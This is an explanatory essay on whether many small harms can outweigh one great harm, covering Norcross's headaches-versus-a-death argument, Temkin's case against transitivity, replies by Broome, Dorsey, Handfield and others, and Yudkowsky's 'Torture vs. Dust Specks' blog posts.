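# Headaches, Lives, Torture and Dust Specks: Can Many Small Harms Outweigh One Great One?

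## Norcross on headaches and human lives

In moral philosophy, aggregation means adding up harms or benefits to different people to decide which outcome is better or which act is right. Nearly everyone aggregates sometimes. For example, most people think that a rescuer who can reach either five drowning strangers or one should go to the five. People disagree more when the harms on the two sides differ greatly in size. According to full aggregation, enough small harms, however small, can outweigh any great harm, so some number of mild headaches is worse than a death. Many people find this hard to believe. One of the main arguments for it is a spectrum argument, which goes from a great harm to many tiny ones through a series of small steps, each of which seems to make things worse.

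In *Comparing Harms*, the philosopher Alastair Norcross (1997) starts with a case in which a vast number of people have fairly minor headaches. The headaches will last another hour unless someone kills one innocent person, which would end them at once. Is it permissible to kill that person?

The case is awkward for consequentialists, who judge an act only by how good its outcome is compared with the alternatives. If the world with the death and no headaches is at least as good as the world with the headaches and no death, a consequentialist has to permit the killing. A deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong even when they bring about the best outcome, can accept the same ranking and still refuse to kill. The comparison also assumes that other things are equal, meaning that the two worlds differ only in the headaches and the death. For instance, nobody crashes a car because of a headache,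 and the death does not set off a riot.

Norcross thinks that some finite number of headaches would make the killing permissible, and that this is much less embarrassing for consequentialists than it looks.

### From a death to a headache

The obvious view for a consequentialist is that no number of mild headaches is worse than one death. Norcross grants that this "endpoint judgement" is plausible at first, but it is hard to justify. It can't rest on the principle that a worse harm always outweighs any number of milder ones. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but hardly anyone thinks that one person's sprain is worse than headaches for billions. So enough headaches can outweigh a sprain. Enough sprains can outweigh a broken ankle, and so on through worse and worse injuries, until some kind of mutilation, if enough people suffer it, outweighs a death.

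This gives the sequence Norcross needs when read from the top. One death is less bad than some number of mutilations, which are less bad than some larger number of a lesser injury. The sequence continues until a great many broken ankles are less bad than even more sprains, and those sprains are less bad than a still larger number of mild headaches. Each comparison is an instance of the step premise, the claim that a slightly lesser harm to many more people, or for much longer, is worse than the original harm.

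Norcross also gives a short version with numbers. He claims that a single death is less bad than a million people each breaking a leg, and that those broken legs are less bad than ten billion people each having a mild headache, or ten thousand headaches for each leg. Together with transitivity, the principle that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B than C, these claims imply that one death is better than ten billion mild headaches. The step from a death to a broken leg is large, but the long version puts mutilation and other injuries in between.

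So there are three claims, each of them attractive:

1. The step premise: every move down the sequence, with enough extra people, makes things worse.
2. Transitivity.
3. The endpoint judgement: no number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

These three claims cannot all be true. The step premise and transitivity together imply that some number of headaches is worse than a death, but the endpoint judgement is that no number is. Any two of the claims are consistent, so the question is which one to give up.

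Norcross gives up the endpoint judgement. Another option is to give up transitivity. Norcross credits Stuart Rachels with devising the first spectrum argument for doing so. Larry Temkin published a version of that argument in 1996, and Norcross spends much of his paper resisting it. A third option is to reject a step in the sequence, on the grounds that some harms are so bad that no number of lesser harms can outweigh them. One can also refuse the question, either by denying that the headaches and the death are comparable or by denying, as defenders of limited aggregation do, that harms may be added up against a much greater one when people decide whom to help.

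### Refusing to compare

Norcross calls two outcomes incomparable if neither is better than the other and they are not even roughly equal in value. If no number of headaches is comparable with a death, then no number is worse than a death, and the consequentialist seems to avoid the conclusion that preventing enough headaches could justify letting someone die.

Norcross has two objections. The first is that people who oppose the killing think it is worse than letting the headaches continue, not incomparable with it. They normally add that letting the headaches continue is permissible, and even obligatory. But incomparability is symmetrical, so it gives no reason to forbid one option and allow the other.

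The second objection is that incomparability may not rule out the killing. That depends on how a consequentialist defines a permissible act. If a permissible act must be at least as good as every alternative, the killing is impermissible, but so is leaving the headaches alone, and the agent cannot avoid doing wrong. If an act is permissible as long as no alternative is better, the killing is permissible.

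These objections seem right insofar as incomparability alone is supposed to justify forbidding the killing. Someone who wants to forbid it has to say that the death is worse.

### Lives that no number of headaches can outweigh

The most direct way to say so is to give lives lexical priority. A value has lexical priority over a lesser one if any amount of it outweighs every amount of the lesser one. (The term comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.) On this view the sequence fails at its first step, because one death is worse than any number of mutilations.

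Norcross asks whether anyone can seriously believe this, since it implies that one person's death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. He claims only to show what accepting that involves, not to refute someone who accepts it. A break further down, at some harm short of death, seems even less plausible to him.

Dale Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, Lives and Value*, defends a break further down. To show that the puzzle bears on what people ought to do, and not only on which outcome is worse, Dorsey describes a room with two buttons, one of which cures billions of headaches while the other saves one person from death. Many people think it would be wrong to cure the headaches. Dorsey explains this with an account of well-being on which the success of a person's deliberative projects matters most to how their life goes. These projects are the major plans and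 relationships that shape a whole life or a large part of it, and that the person endorses with a clear view of what they involve. He concludes that a harm that wrecks such a project, as death does, is worse than any number of harms that do not, such as mild headaches.

Dorsey's appeal to projects is better than simply claiming that death is special. Severe mutilation presumably wrecks projects too, so Dorsey can agree with Norcross that mutilating everyone would be worse than one death. He also doesn't have to say that an extra minute of life beats any amount of pleasure, since his view concerns projects and not lengths of life. Dorsey concedes in a note that a person's endorsement of a project falls slightly short of proving lexical priority. It can show that the project is worth the headaches it brings. Showing that it is worth more than any possible number of headaches would also require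 that the person be disposed never to give up the project to avoid them.

Dorsey's view runs into difficulty at the line between harms that wreck life projects and harms that are almost bad enough to do so. Julius Schönherr (2018), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, imagines Bob, whose life project is to play the trombone. Pressing a red button will give Bob headaches whenever he hears a trombone, so that he has to take up the flute, his second choice. Pressing a green button will give everyone on Earth headaches as strong as they can be without upsetting anybody's main plans. If nobody presses either button, both things happen. Dorsey's view seems to imply that we should press the green button, which looks badly wrong. Schönherr then adapts the case to a version of the view that counts only harms that rule out every worthwhile project. Now the red button condemns Bob to a miserable life of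 migraines, and the green one makes everyone else give up almost all of their projects. Sparing Bob still looks like the wrong choice.

Schönherr thinks Dorsey can't explain the problem away by saying that "project" is vague, and he has a good example. A million people could have terrible migraines for a month without any of them having to abandon a life plan. This isn't a borderline case, yet it is still hard to believe that Bob's switch to the flute is worse.

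### Broome on continuity

John Broome (2010), in *No Argument against the Continuity of Value*, replied to Dorsey that the argument for the headache conclusion is invalid. Dorsey had taken it to be valid, and so thought that anyone who denies the conclusion must deny a premise. He denied continuity, the premise that for every harm there is some lesser harm, enough of which outweighs it. Broome answered that one can accept both continuity and transitivity and still say that no number of headaches outweighs a life.

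The reason is that continuity guarantees that for every harm there is some lesser harm, enough cases of which would outweigh it, but not how much less severe that harm is. If death scores 100 for severity and a mild headache scores 1, the chain might go from 100 to 75, then 62.5, 56.25, 53.125 and so on, halving the distance to 50 each time. Enough cases of each harm would outweigh the one before, yet the chain would continue forever without reaching 50, let alone 1.

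The rising series bears on Norcross because his general claim goes from lesser harms to worse ones. He writes that for each harm short of the worst one, there is a worse harm that enough of the lesser one can outweigh. A chain of ever worse harms that begins with a headache could satisfy this claim at every step without ever getting nearly as bad as a death. Erik Carlson, in *Aggregating harms*, also argues that Norcross's main argument depends on a false assumption.

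This weakens the argument less than it first appears to, because Norcross does not rely only on the general claim. He names some of the steps, and a chain with a definite number of steps cannot converge on anything. Schönherr repairs Dorsey's argument in a similar way. His chain runs from the premature death of a young person, through serious migraines seven, six and five days a week, down to a single barely noticeable headache that lasts one minute. It is worse for ten people to have migraines six days a week than for one person to have them every day, and worse still for a hundred people to have them five days a week. If every step is like that, the conclusion follows.

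Broome (2025) answers this kind of argument in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, though he discusses populations at different levels of well-being rather than headaches. Given transitivity, assuming a finite chain in which every step goes the right way is equivalent to assuming the conclusion. He also doubts that intuition supports the assumption. To take the chain all the way down, there must be one size of small reduction in severity that greater numbers can make up for every time. This is a stronger claim than that for every harm there is some small reduction that numbers can make up for, and intuition is not good at distinguishing the two.

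The equivalence is a weak objection by itself, since the migraine steps are plausible whatever one thinks of the conclusion. The more useful lesson is that someone who holds the endpoint judgement need not identify any harm that is different in kind from the rest. Suppose, as a toy example, that the first headache counts for 1, the second for a half, the third for a quarter and so on, so that any number of headaches counts for less than 2. Each sprain counts for 1.2, however many there are, and a death counts for 5. Then two headaches (1.5) outweigh a sprain, and five sprains (6) outweigh a death. But no number of headaches outweighs a death, because no number of headaches outweighs five sprains.

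Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz proved a general result of this kind in 2015. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, explains the result as showing that the step-by-step argument does not refute lexical views in general, even if each harm in the sequence can be outweighed by enough of the next milder harm. This helps to interpret Bob's case, which counts against the idea that *one* wrecked project outweighs any number of lesser harms, but not against the idea that enough wrecked projects do.

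In the toy example, the fourth person's headache hurts just as much as the first person's but adds only an eighth as much to the total. Most people who aggregate at all would want to know why. Broome denies that, in the case of populations, accepting a limit commits anyone to this sort of diminishing value, but he accepts that the rate at which extra people make up for a loss of well-being must eventually fall.

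### Speed limits

Norcross remarks that a reader might by this point think he is arguing against consequentialism. In the last part of his paper, he tries to show that nearly everyone already accepts something very like killing one person to spare others headaches.

Norcross's example is the speed limit. Higher limits lead to more deaths, both from crashes and from the air pollution caused by burning more fuel. In return, society gets convenience. Yet most people do not think that the United States has a duty to impose a national limit of 50 miles an hour. Some readers will decide on reflection that it does, but they then have to say whether the duty extends to a limit of 40 or 30, or to a ban on private cars.

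The number of deaths involved may be large. In *Trading Lives*, Frank Fair cites a 1996 newspaper report that traffic deaths in Texas had risen by 17 per cent, or more than 40 a month, since the state began raising its speed limits, though he warns against inferring cause and effect directly from the figures.

If it is acceptable to let people die for convenience on the roads, what makes the headache case different? Norcross goes through eight candidates.

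One objection is that nobody knows who the victims of a higher speed limit are. Norcross replies with two cases in which accidents at power plants have killed almost everyone in New York City. In the first, the governor has the few survivors rounded up, takes their names and kills them. In the second, he drops a hydrogen bomb on the city, which is no better even though nobody will ever find out who had survived. Norcross thinks it makes no difference even if there is no fact about who would have lived. Suppose a truly random device is about to spare one of two condemned prisoners, and an official unplugs it, so that both die. There is no particular prisoner whom the official killed, but what he did is morally equivalent to killing one person.

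Many victims of fast roads never accepted the risk, so consent does not separate their deaths from the headache case. Some breathe the exhaust without ever going near a car, some are children, and plenty of adults have no other way to get to a shop or a doctor. The fact that the victims shared in the benefits of fast roads does not separate the cases either. The headache case would seem no better if the victim had one of the headaches herself and got relief from it just before she died.

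The real objection to low speed limits may be that they are paternalistic. Norcross answers that children travel on highways too, although they cannot decide for themselves whether to take the risk. Dorsey replies that one could accept high limits for adults and require children to travel in the safest way possible. This position is consistent, but no parent or government behaves this way, and Norcross's argument is about what people already accept. Dorsey's reply also does not address the people who breathe the exhaust. Michael Ridge objected to the speed-limit argument as well, and Norcross answered him in *Speed Limits, Human Lives, and Convenience* (1998).

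Most people will distinguish the two cases by saying that the headache case involves killing, whereas a government that leaves the speed limit alone only lets people die. Norcross asks how much worse killing is supposed to be. If killing one person is as bad as letting a hundred die, and enough convenience can justify letting one person die, then a hundred times as much can justify a killing. The headache conclusion would still follow, with a larger number of headaches. To avoid it, killing one person would have to be worse than letting any number of people die, which would make it worse than letting every sentient being in the universe die, including that person.

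The same goes for the difference between intending a death and merely foreseeing it. Norcross also considers the two distinctions together. In his example, a bomb that will destroy all life on Earth is about to go off because its sensor will detect a man who has wandered into Disneyland. A sharpshooter can prevent this only by killing him. Although shooting him would be intentional killing and not shooting would merely let everyone die, including him, surely she should shoot.

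A neater reply is probably the strongest point in this part of the paper. If the headache case were so repellent because it involves killing, a version without killing should be acceptable. Suppose Fred has the only cure for an outbreak of headaches in a neighbouring town, where everyone gets a mild one from two until three each afternoon. On his way to the last train that will get him there in time, he passes a baby drowning in a pond. He can easily save the baby, but he will miss the train. If he walks on, he neither kills the baby nor intends her death. Most people will find it hard to accept that any number of headaches could make it right to walk on, about as hard as they found the original case. So the ban on killing was not what made the original case hard to accept.

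However, the drowning baby example does not show that the headache and highway cases are morally alike. Except for killing and intending, Norcross considers the possible explanations for the difference between the cases one at a time. A speed limit spreads a small risk over a very large number of people, most of whom gain from it, and many of whom chose to be on the road. Even if none of these features explains the difference alone, they might explain it together. Norcross argues the point about small risks separately in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998). Carlson also finds the analogy dubious.

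Fair questions whether the speed limit example really trades lives for convenience. Slow travel uses up time that people could spend productively, and lost production may cause deaths. Fair mentions an estimate that every $7.5 million spent on regulation causes one death by lowering living standards. If so, a society that rejects a limit of 35 miles an hour may be accepting some deaths to prevent more, with convenience as a side benefit. The example would then be weak evidence that many headaches can outweigh a life. But Fair doubts that the time saved in Texas was worth 40 deaths a month, and it is hard to believe that ordinary drivers who like a higher limit have done this calculation.

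Fair also complains that the argument is a *tu quoque*, a charge that the critics are no better. Even if nobody else can justify the speed limit, it does not follow that consequentialists are right about headaches. This is true, but Norcross concludes only that the headache case is "not a decisive strike" against consequentialism. He admits that he has looked for a difference between the two cases about as hard as one can expect of somebody who does not believe there is one, and he leaves the rest of the search to his opponents.

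## Temkin's case against transitivity

Norcross keeps transitivity and gives up the judgement that no number of headaches is worse than a death. Larry Temkin, a philosopher at Rutgers University, finds such judgements much harder to give up, and has long asked whether we should give up transitivity instead. His best-known argument concerns pain within a single life, so it doesn't raise questions of fairness between people.

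### Torture and mosquito bites

In *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, a lecture on his 2012 book *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) describes two questions he asks audiences. The first is which they would choose if they, or someone they love, had to suffer either a certain pain for a certain time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone chooses the shorter pain.

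He then asks them to compare two very long lives. The first has fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture so bad that the victim spends every waking moment wishing to be dead. Afterwards a pill erases the memory of the pain, and the torture has no lasting effects. The second life has no torture but sixteen mosquito bites a month. Nearly everyone prefers the second life, however long the two lives last.

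These answers conflict with transitivity, as the step premise and the endpoint judgement do in the headache case. Here each step replaces the pain with a slightly milder one that lasts twice as long, until the pain is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month.

Temkin generalises the two answers into two Standard Views. The First Standard View, a form of the step premise, is that a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts sufficiently longer. The Second Standard View, a form of the endpoint judgement, is that a pain that seriously damages someone's life is worse than a much milder one that hardly affects it, even if the milder pain lasts for virtually any length of time. He holds parallel views about harms to different numbers of people. Voorhoeve (2013) objects in *Vaulting Intuition* that phrases like "virtually any" are too vague for the contradiction to follow. Temkin can easily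 replace "virtually any" with "any", since most of his audiences seem happy to accept the stronger wording.

Temkin estimates that well over 95 per cent of the thousands of people he has asked gave each of these answers. At the lecture, about forty people all agreed on the opening question, and only one dissented on the mosquito bites. If the estimates are right, at least 90 per cent of people give both answers, so their views conflict with transitivity.

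But these are a speaker's estimates, not survey results. Audiences also answer the opening question without hearing any intensities or durations. Temkin counts this in his favour, because it suggests that people accept a general truth. It might also mean that they haven't noticed how much they are agreeing to. Voorhoeve objects that Temkin has no proper evidence about what people think. The only relevant study he knows of, by Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden in 2010, found that a minority of respondents accepted both sides of the corresponding conflict in choices between people. The polls are decent evidence that both answers are attractive on first hearing, which Temkin's argument needs. They can't show that people would still accept both answers after seeing the conflict, let alone that both are true.

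### Ten steps from torture to a limp

In 1996 Temkin offered a numerical version, which Norcross discusses in a note. It uses a scale of pain on which a mildly annoying hangnail scores 1, a moderately uncomfortable limp 11 and excruciating torture 100. The sequence starts with two days of torture, and each step cuts the intensity by 20 per cent and doubles the duration.

| Steps taken | Intensity | Duration | Intensity × days |
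|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 days | 200 |
| 1 | 80 | 4 days | 320 |
| 5 | 33 | 64 days | about 2,100 |
| 10 | 11 | 2,048 days (5.6 years) | about 22,000 |

Each step multiplies the total in the last column by 1.6, so after ten steps the total is about 110 times as large. Yet Temkin judges that two days of torture are worse than 5.6 years of the limp. If he is right, the badness of a pain is not simply its intensity times its duration.

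Norcross doubts the scale, which makes torture only about nine times as bad as a limp. He once had such a limp while recovering from torn ankle ligaments, and he reports that the fresh tear hurt far more than nine times as much as the limp. A skilled torturer could presumably do much worse. If torture were a thousand times as bad as the limp, it would take 31 steps of 20 per cent to get from one to the other, and the limp would last for about 12 million years.

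### Can goodness depend on the comparison?

Transitivity is one of the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. It also supports much everyday reasoning. Temkin describes a buyer choosing among seven cars who compares two at a time and discards the worse one. Six comparisons are enough to find the best car, but only if no discarded car is better than the eventual winner.

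Some philosophers, including John Broome, think transitivity is true because of what "better than" means. Temkin thinks that whether it is true depends instead on what goodness is like, and he contrasts two accounts of goodness. According to the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on what that outcome is like in itself. Each outcome then has something like a score, and one outcome is better than another if its score is higher. Since "higher than" is transitive for numbers, "better than" is transitive too.

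According to the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter in judging an outcome can depend on the alternative it is compared with. People more or less multiply intensity by duration when they compare neighbouring lives in the sequence, but when they compare the torture with the mosquito bites, they consider how each pain affects the life as a whole. If both ways of judging are correct for the comparisons in which they are used, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

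This is a helpful diagnosis, but the link between the two accounts and transitivity is looser than Temkin suggests. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, argues that the Internal Aspects View guarantees transitivity only if all values fit on a single scale. Handfield gives a good example in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*. Call one person more "ertnog" than another if she is at least two inches taller or, when their heights are closer than that, if she is heavier. Suppose Ann is 70 inches tall and weighs 200 pounds, Beth is 71 inches and 180 pounds, and Cara is 72 inches and 160 pounds. Then Ann is more ertnog than Beth, Beth more than Cara, and Cara more than Ann, even though no one's height or weight depends on whom she is compared with.

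If we replace height with mildness of pain and weight with shortness of pain, the result looks a lot like Temkin's sequence. So a rule that combines two fixed dimensions without adding them up can produce cycles, even if values don't shift with the comparison. Muñoz leaves open whether any such rule is a plausible account of value.

Handfield also argues that values could shift with the alternatives while "better than" stays transitive. If the goodness of an outcome depends on which options are available, the natural way to test transitivity is to hold the options fixed, but Temkin's examples compare A with B when only those two are available, then B with C, then A with C. Temkin objects that transitivity with fixed options would be of little use to someone like the car buyer, who relies on earlier comparisons after the options have changed. Handfield replies that it still guarantees that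 at least one option is no worse than any other, which is more important. This seems right, but fixing the options doesn't settle how to rank the whole sequence when every life in it is available, and that ranking requires rejecting either the judgement about one of the steps or the judgement about the endpoints.

For many years Temkin argued that transitivity fails, but he has since called that claim too strong and misleading. He now thinks that transitivity and the two Standard Views cannot all be true, and that each would be very hard to give up. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who saves each one as it falls by letting go of another. He already agrees that intransitivity is hard to live with, so critics of his current view have to show that one of the other premises is easier to give up.

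### Hangnails for 32 million years

Norcross objects to the endpoint judgement in Temkin's 1996 version, in which the lives run from A, with two years of torture, to Y, with a mild hangnail. The duration of the pain doubles at each step, so the hangnail in Y lasts more than 32 million years.

Such a long life is hard to imagine. Norcross thinks that people picture two years of torture as a large part of a life, when in A it is the equivalent of 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years. He thinks they also underestimate the hangnail, because even having one for a decade is hard to imagine. He adds that A would clearly not seem worse than Y if the torture came in ten-second bursts every five years. This point is weaker, because spreading the torture out may change how bad it is. Horta (2014, *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*) considers a year of continuous torture worse than the same amount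 in five-second bursts, and criticises Temkin's mosquito-bite example for also introducing interruptions.

Temkin replied that the sequence might be much shorter, since twelve small steps are enough to get from red to violet through the colours of the spectrum. If pain is similar, the hangnail would need to last only 8,192 years. Norcross answers that nobody knows how large a step in pain corresponds to the step from yellow to yellowish green. The colour analogy also doesn't show whether twice as much of the milder pain is clearly worse, which is what matters. Temkin later tried an analogy with height, in which seven steps of two inches lead from a very short man to a very tall one. Voorhoeve objects that this shows at most how small differences in height add up, not how differences in pain do.

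Voorhoeve also suggests why people might give inconsistent answers even if "better than" is transitive. Experiments suggest that when two options are similar in one respect, people give too much weight to the other. Neighbouring pains are similar in intensity, so people focus on duration. When they compare torture with mosquito bites, they focus on the huge difference in intensity, and other experiments suggest that people often neglect how long a pain lasts. Temkin asks in reply whether Voorhoeve would really prefer four years at an intensity of 596 to two years at 597. He probably would not. But a sequence that lowered the intensity by one unit and doubled the duration at each step would end with a pain that lasts longer than the age of the universe. For the sequence to fit into an imaginable life, the steps must be larger, and then it is less obvious that every step makes things worse.

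Norcross next objects to the idea that only more suffering of the same terrible kind could be worse than two years of torture. He imagines a life of tasteless food, unfulfilling relationships, uncomfortable clothes, a tedious job with contemptible colleagues, a draughty room with a lumpy bed, and a hangnail. Such a life might well not be worth living. Life A is worth living despite the torture, because it is so long and otherwise so good. So the dreary life is worse than A, though it contains nothing like torture.

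The example refutes the idea it was meant to refute, but Temkin doesn't need that idea. The Second Standard View concerns harms that have little effect on a life, and a lifetime of bad relationships and pointless work is not that kind of harm. Norcross admits he has not proved that hangnails alone could outweigh the torture.

He tries to get closer with the example of Bart and Lisa. Lisa starts with 2 years of torture and 998 years of bliss, and Bart starts with 100 years that are blissful except for a hangnail. Suppose these are equally good. Lisa then gets 10,000 more years of bliss, and Bart gets 10,900 more years with the hangnail. Suppose these additions are equally good too. Each has now lived for 11,000 years, and neither life seems better. But the endpoint judgement implies that Bart's is better, because Lisa had the torture and Bart only the hangnail. The argument assumes that equally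 good parts add up to equally good wholes. Many people will accept this, but someone who thinks that how good something is depends on what it is compared with has a reason not to.

### The break that remains

Norcross's most important objection concerns what could explain the endpoint judgement. Temkin suggested that the badness of torture might range from 0 to 10, with two years scoring 7, while a hangnail could never score more than 1, however long it lasted. These scores are inconsistent with the step premise. If B is worse than A, the pain in B must score more than 7, the pain in C must score more than that, and so on, so the scores can never come down to 1.

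Norcross then makes the point without numbers. Suppose that some feature of A explains why it is worse than any life with just hangnail pain, and call a life with this feature miserable. A is miserable and Y is not, so somewhere in the sequence a miserable life comes just before one that isn't. Surely the miserable life is not the better of the two, yet the step premise implies that it is.

A defender of the Essentially Comparative View can deny that the explanation lies in any fixed feature of A. However, a similar break appears even without such a feature if we compare each pain in the sequence with the original two years of torture instead of with its neighbour. Three years of torture at the same intensity are worse than those two years, but no amount of hangnail pain is. So somewhere in the sequence, a pain that would be worse than the two years of torture if it lasted long enough is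 followed by a slightly milder pain that would not be worse however long it lasted. This follows from the endpoint judgement and the finite number of steps, without assuming transitivity.

The step premise is attractive because it seems absurd that a tiny difference in intensity should matter more than any difference in duration. But if more time can make up for slightly less pain when two neighbouring pains are compared directly, it looks arbitrary to deny that it can when each is compared with the torture. People who give up transitivity over the spectrum argument hope to avoid a sharp break between pains that are almost the same, but they still end up with one when they compare those pains with the torture. This is probably the best reason not to give up transitivity over the argument.

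### Living with cycles

The traditional argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and currently has A. She pays a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She now has A again but is three pennies poorer, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

Temkin argues that being open to this kind of exploitation does not by itself make a person irrational. Voorhoeve is sympathetic to this argument, though he rejects most of Temkin's case against transitivity. Kraut, in a review of *Rethinking the Good*, suggests refusing to pay for one swap after another. Handfield points out that this requires people to act against their own preferences at some point. That is a real drawback, but the money pump still bears more on how to deal with traders than on whether one life can be better than another.

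A dominance argument is harder to dismiss. It involves a hundred pains, numbered from 1, which is torture, to 100, which is barely noticeable but lasts for an immense time. Each is worse than the one before, but pain 1 is worse than pain 100. The comparison is between suffering all the odd-numbered pains and suffering all the even-numbered ones. Pain 2 is worse than pain 1, pain 4 is worse than pain 3, and so on to 100, so the even-numbered pains seem worse. But pain 3 is also worse than pain 2, pain 5 is worse than pain 4, and so on to 99, and pain 1 is worse than pain 100. So the odd-numbered pains seem worse as well, which would make each collection worse than the other.

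This is much stranger than a cycle of three. Even Kraut, who suspects that transitivity has exceptions, finds it hard to believe that A could be better than B while B is better than A. The best reply is to deny that replacing every part of a collection with something worse must make the whole collection worse. On the Essentially Comparative View, a comparison that holds between two pains need not hold between collections of such pains. This reply is consistent, but it rejects another principle that most people would have accepted. Nebel (2018) raises a further problem. In sequences that mix good and bad experiences, the reasoning behind the cycles implies that a good outcome can be worse than one that isn't good.

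Norcross also considers what to do in such cases. He imagines a runaway trolley with three cars, heading for a three-way fork. If even one car takes the left track, one person dies. On the middle track, a million people break their legs, and on the right track, ten billion people get mild headaches. If the driver does nothing, one car goes down each track and all three harms occur. He can instead press one of three buttons, each of which sends all the cars down a single track.

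Suppose the driver thinks one death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Doing nothing is clearly the worst option, but each button is worse than one of the others. If he may choose an option only if no other is better, then he may not choose any of them, including doing nothing.

Kraut is not very worried by this. He argues that people already have to pass up options just as good as the one they choose, and that passing up a better one is only somewhat more painful. When the best standard produces a cycle, they can fall back on a second-best standard that doesn't. This is sensible advice for hiring or buying a car, but it is less comforting in the trolley case, where somebody's life would depend on the second-best standard. Horta makes the related complaint that giving up transitivity offers no guidance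 to someone who must choose from the whole sequence. That person still faces the conflict between the Standard Views that produced the puzzle.

### Steps that are neither better nor worse

Perhaps some steps in the sequence make things neither worse nor better, because the neighbouring outcomes are incommensurable, which is close to what Norcross means by incomparable. One such pair would be enough to prevent transitivity from establishing the conclusion about the mosquito bites. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) develop a similar idea for a sequence of populations, arguing that some are only *almost* better than the ones before and that "almost better" is not transitive.

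Vagueness could break the chain in a similar way, if for some neighbours there is no definite answer about which is better. This would make the spectrum argument a relative of the sorites paradox, in which removing hairs one at a time from a full head leads to the conclusion that a man with no hair is not bald. Temkin denies that his argument is a sorites, and Kraut thinks his case for this is completely successful. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, accepts that the two kinds of argument differ in form, but thinks that vagueness may often be the most natural explanation of what goes wrong in spectrum arguments.

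Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, agree that both replies work formally, but argue that they have bigger drawbacks than their defenders have noticed. To block the usual argument, the incommensurability or indeterminacy has to be "radical". At some step in the pain sequence, no increase in duration, even a millionfold one, could make the barely milder pain definitely worse than the pain before it. In ordinary cases, a large enough improvement can decide the comparison. If a career in law and a career in music are incommensurable, for example, a large enough rise in the lawyer's salary may make law the better career.

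That is hard to believe, though not as hard as the claim that the longer pain would definitely be better. Handfield also has a good reason to prefer incommensurability to cycles. Many philosophers already accept that some values are incommensurable, and an agent facing incommensurable options can at least choose one that is not worse than any other.

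## Yudkowsky's torture and dust specks, and how readers took it up

Norcross's question also reached the blogs. In November 2006 the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether a cost-benefit test could ever justify one person's terrible death if it relieved billions of headaches for one second. He avoided a straight answer. His co-blogger at Marginal Revolution answered yes in *Headaches*, because people make this trade every day. Some coal miners will die horribly, yet few people think they are morally required to give up electricity. Norcross's speed-limit argument has the same form, except that miners are paid to take the risk.

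A year later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and was one of the first people to work on AI safety, asked a more extreme version of the question on the blog Overcoming Bias. The post is now on LessWrong, the rationality forum he founded. Neither that post nor the two in which he later argued for his answer mentions Norcross or Temkin.

### An inconceivable number of specks

*Torture vs. Dust Specks* appeared on 30 October 2007. Yudkowsky looked for the least bad thing that can happen to someone and chose a dust speck that irritates the eye for a fraction of a second, barely enough to notice. He then asked whether it would be better for one person to be horribly tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people to get a dust speck in the eye.

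The number is written in a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows make a tower of exponents, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A tower of just four threes gives a number with more than three trillion digits. Yudkowsky later explained that he picked a number large enough to make the mathematics unnecessary.

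Yudkowsky wrote that he thought the answer was obvious, but he didn't say what it was because he didn't want to influence the replies. Robin Hanson, an economist who also wrote for the blog, answered "torture" and complained that nobody else had said so in the first 26 comments. One reader objected that two of those comments had. Most people chose the specks.

Many commenters instead changed the question by pointing out that, with so many people blinking, some would crash their cars. Yudkowsky had meant "barely enough to notice" to exclude such effects. The next day he published a follow-up, and MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] A Case Study of Motivated Continuation* quotes a summary of its advice, which is to make a choice even when every option is uncomfortable.

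### A googol at a time

Yudkowsky gave his own answer, torture, in *Circular Altruism* (January 2008). He begins with a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and taking a 90 per cent chance of saving 500, with a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. He says most people prefer the certainty, although the gamble saves 450 lives on average. But when the same options are described as 100 certain deaths or a 10 per cent chance of 500 deaths, most prefer the gamble. He replies "shut up and multiply" to anyone who finds it cold to calculate with lives.

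This example gives little support to Yudkowsky's claim about the specks, because it adds lives to lives, and someone can accept that while denying that specks add up to torture. He uses a spectrum argument to connect specks to torture.

He asks whether one person should be tortured for fifty years or a googol people (10^100) for one second less. Surely, he argues, it is better that only one person suffers. Likewise, it is better to torture a googol people for 49.9999999 years than a googol times as many for 49.9999998 years. Each further step slightly reduces each person's suffering and multiplies the number of victims by a googol. The last step compares some number of people who get two dust specks each with a googol times as many who get one each.

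For this version he replaces 3^^^3 with a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. Each step adds 100 to the exponent, which allows 10^98 steps. Fifty years contain only about 1.6 billion seconds, so removing one second at a time takes a negligible fraction of the steps. That leaves the other steps to make the pain milder, which is necessary because a single second of torture is still much worse than a speck.

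Someone who prefers the smaller number of victims at every step, but prefers the specks to the original torture, has circular preferences. Yudkowsky compares this person to a driver who goes from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, and who may enjoy the drive but doesn't get anywhere. He doesn't discuss Temkin's idea that different comparisons may call for different standards.

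He also names only a few of the steps, and a reader filled in the rest in the comments on *A response to “Torture vs. Dustspeck”*, a LessWrong post. The reader's torturer burns the victim's skin with a hot iron. Each step multiplies the number of victims by ten and cuts both the duration and the area of the burn by less than a billionth. After about 38 billion steps, the victims feel a hot needle for a hundredth of a second, which the reader considers clearly less bad than a speck. The number of victims then has about 38 billion digits, but is still tiny next to 3^^^3. So anyone who prefers the specks to the torture has to say that, at some step, reducing the burn imperceptibly and adding nine new victims for each existing one makes things no worse.

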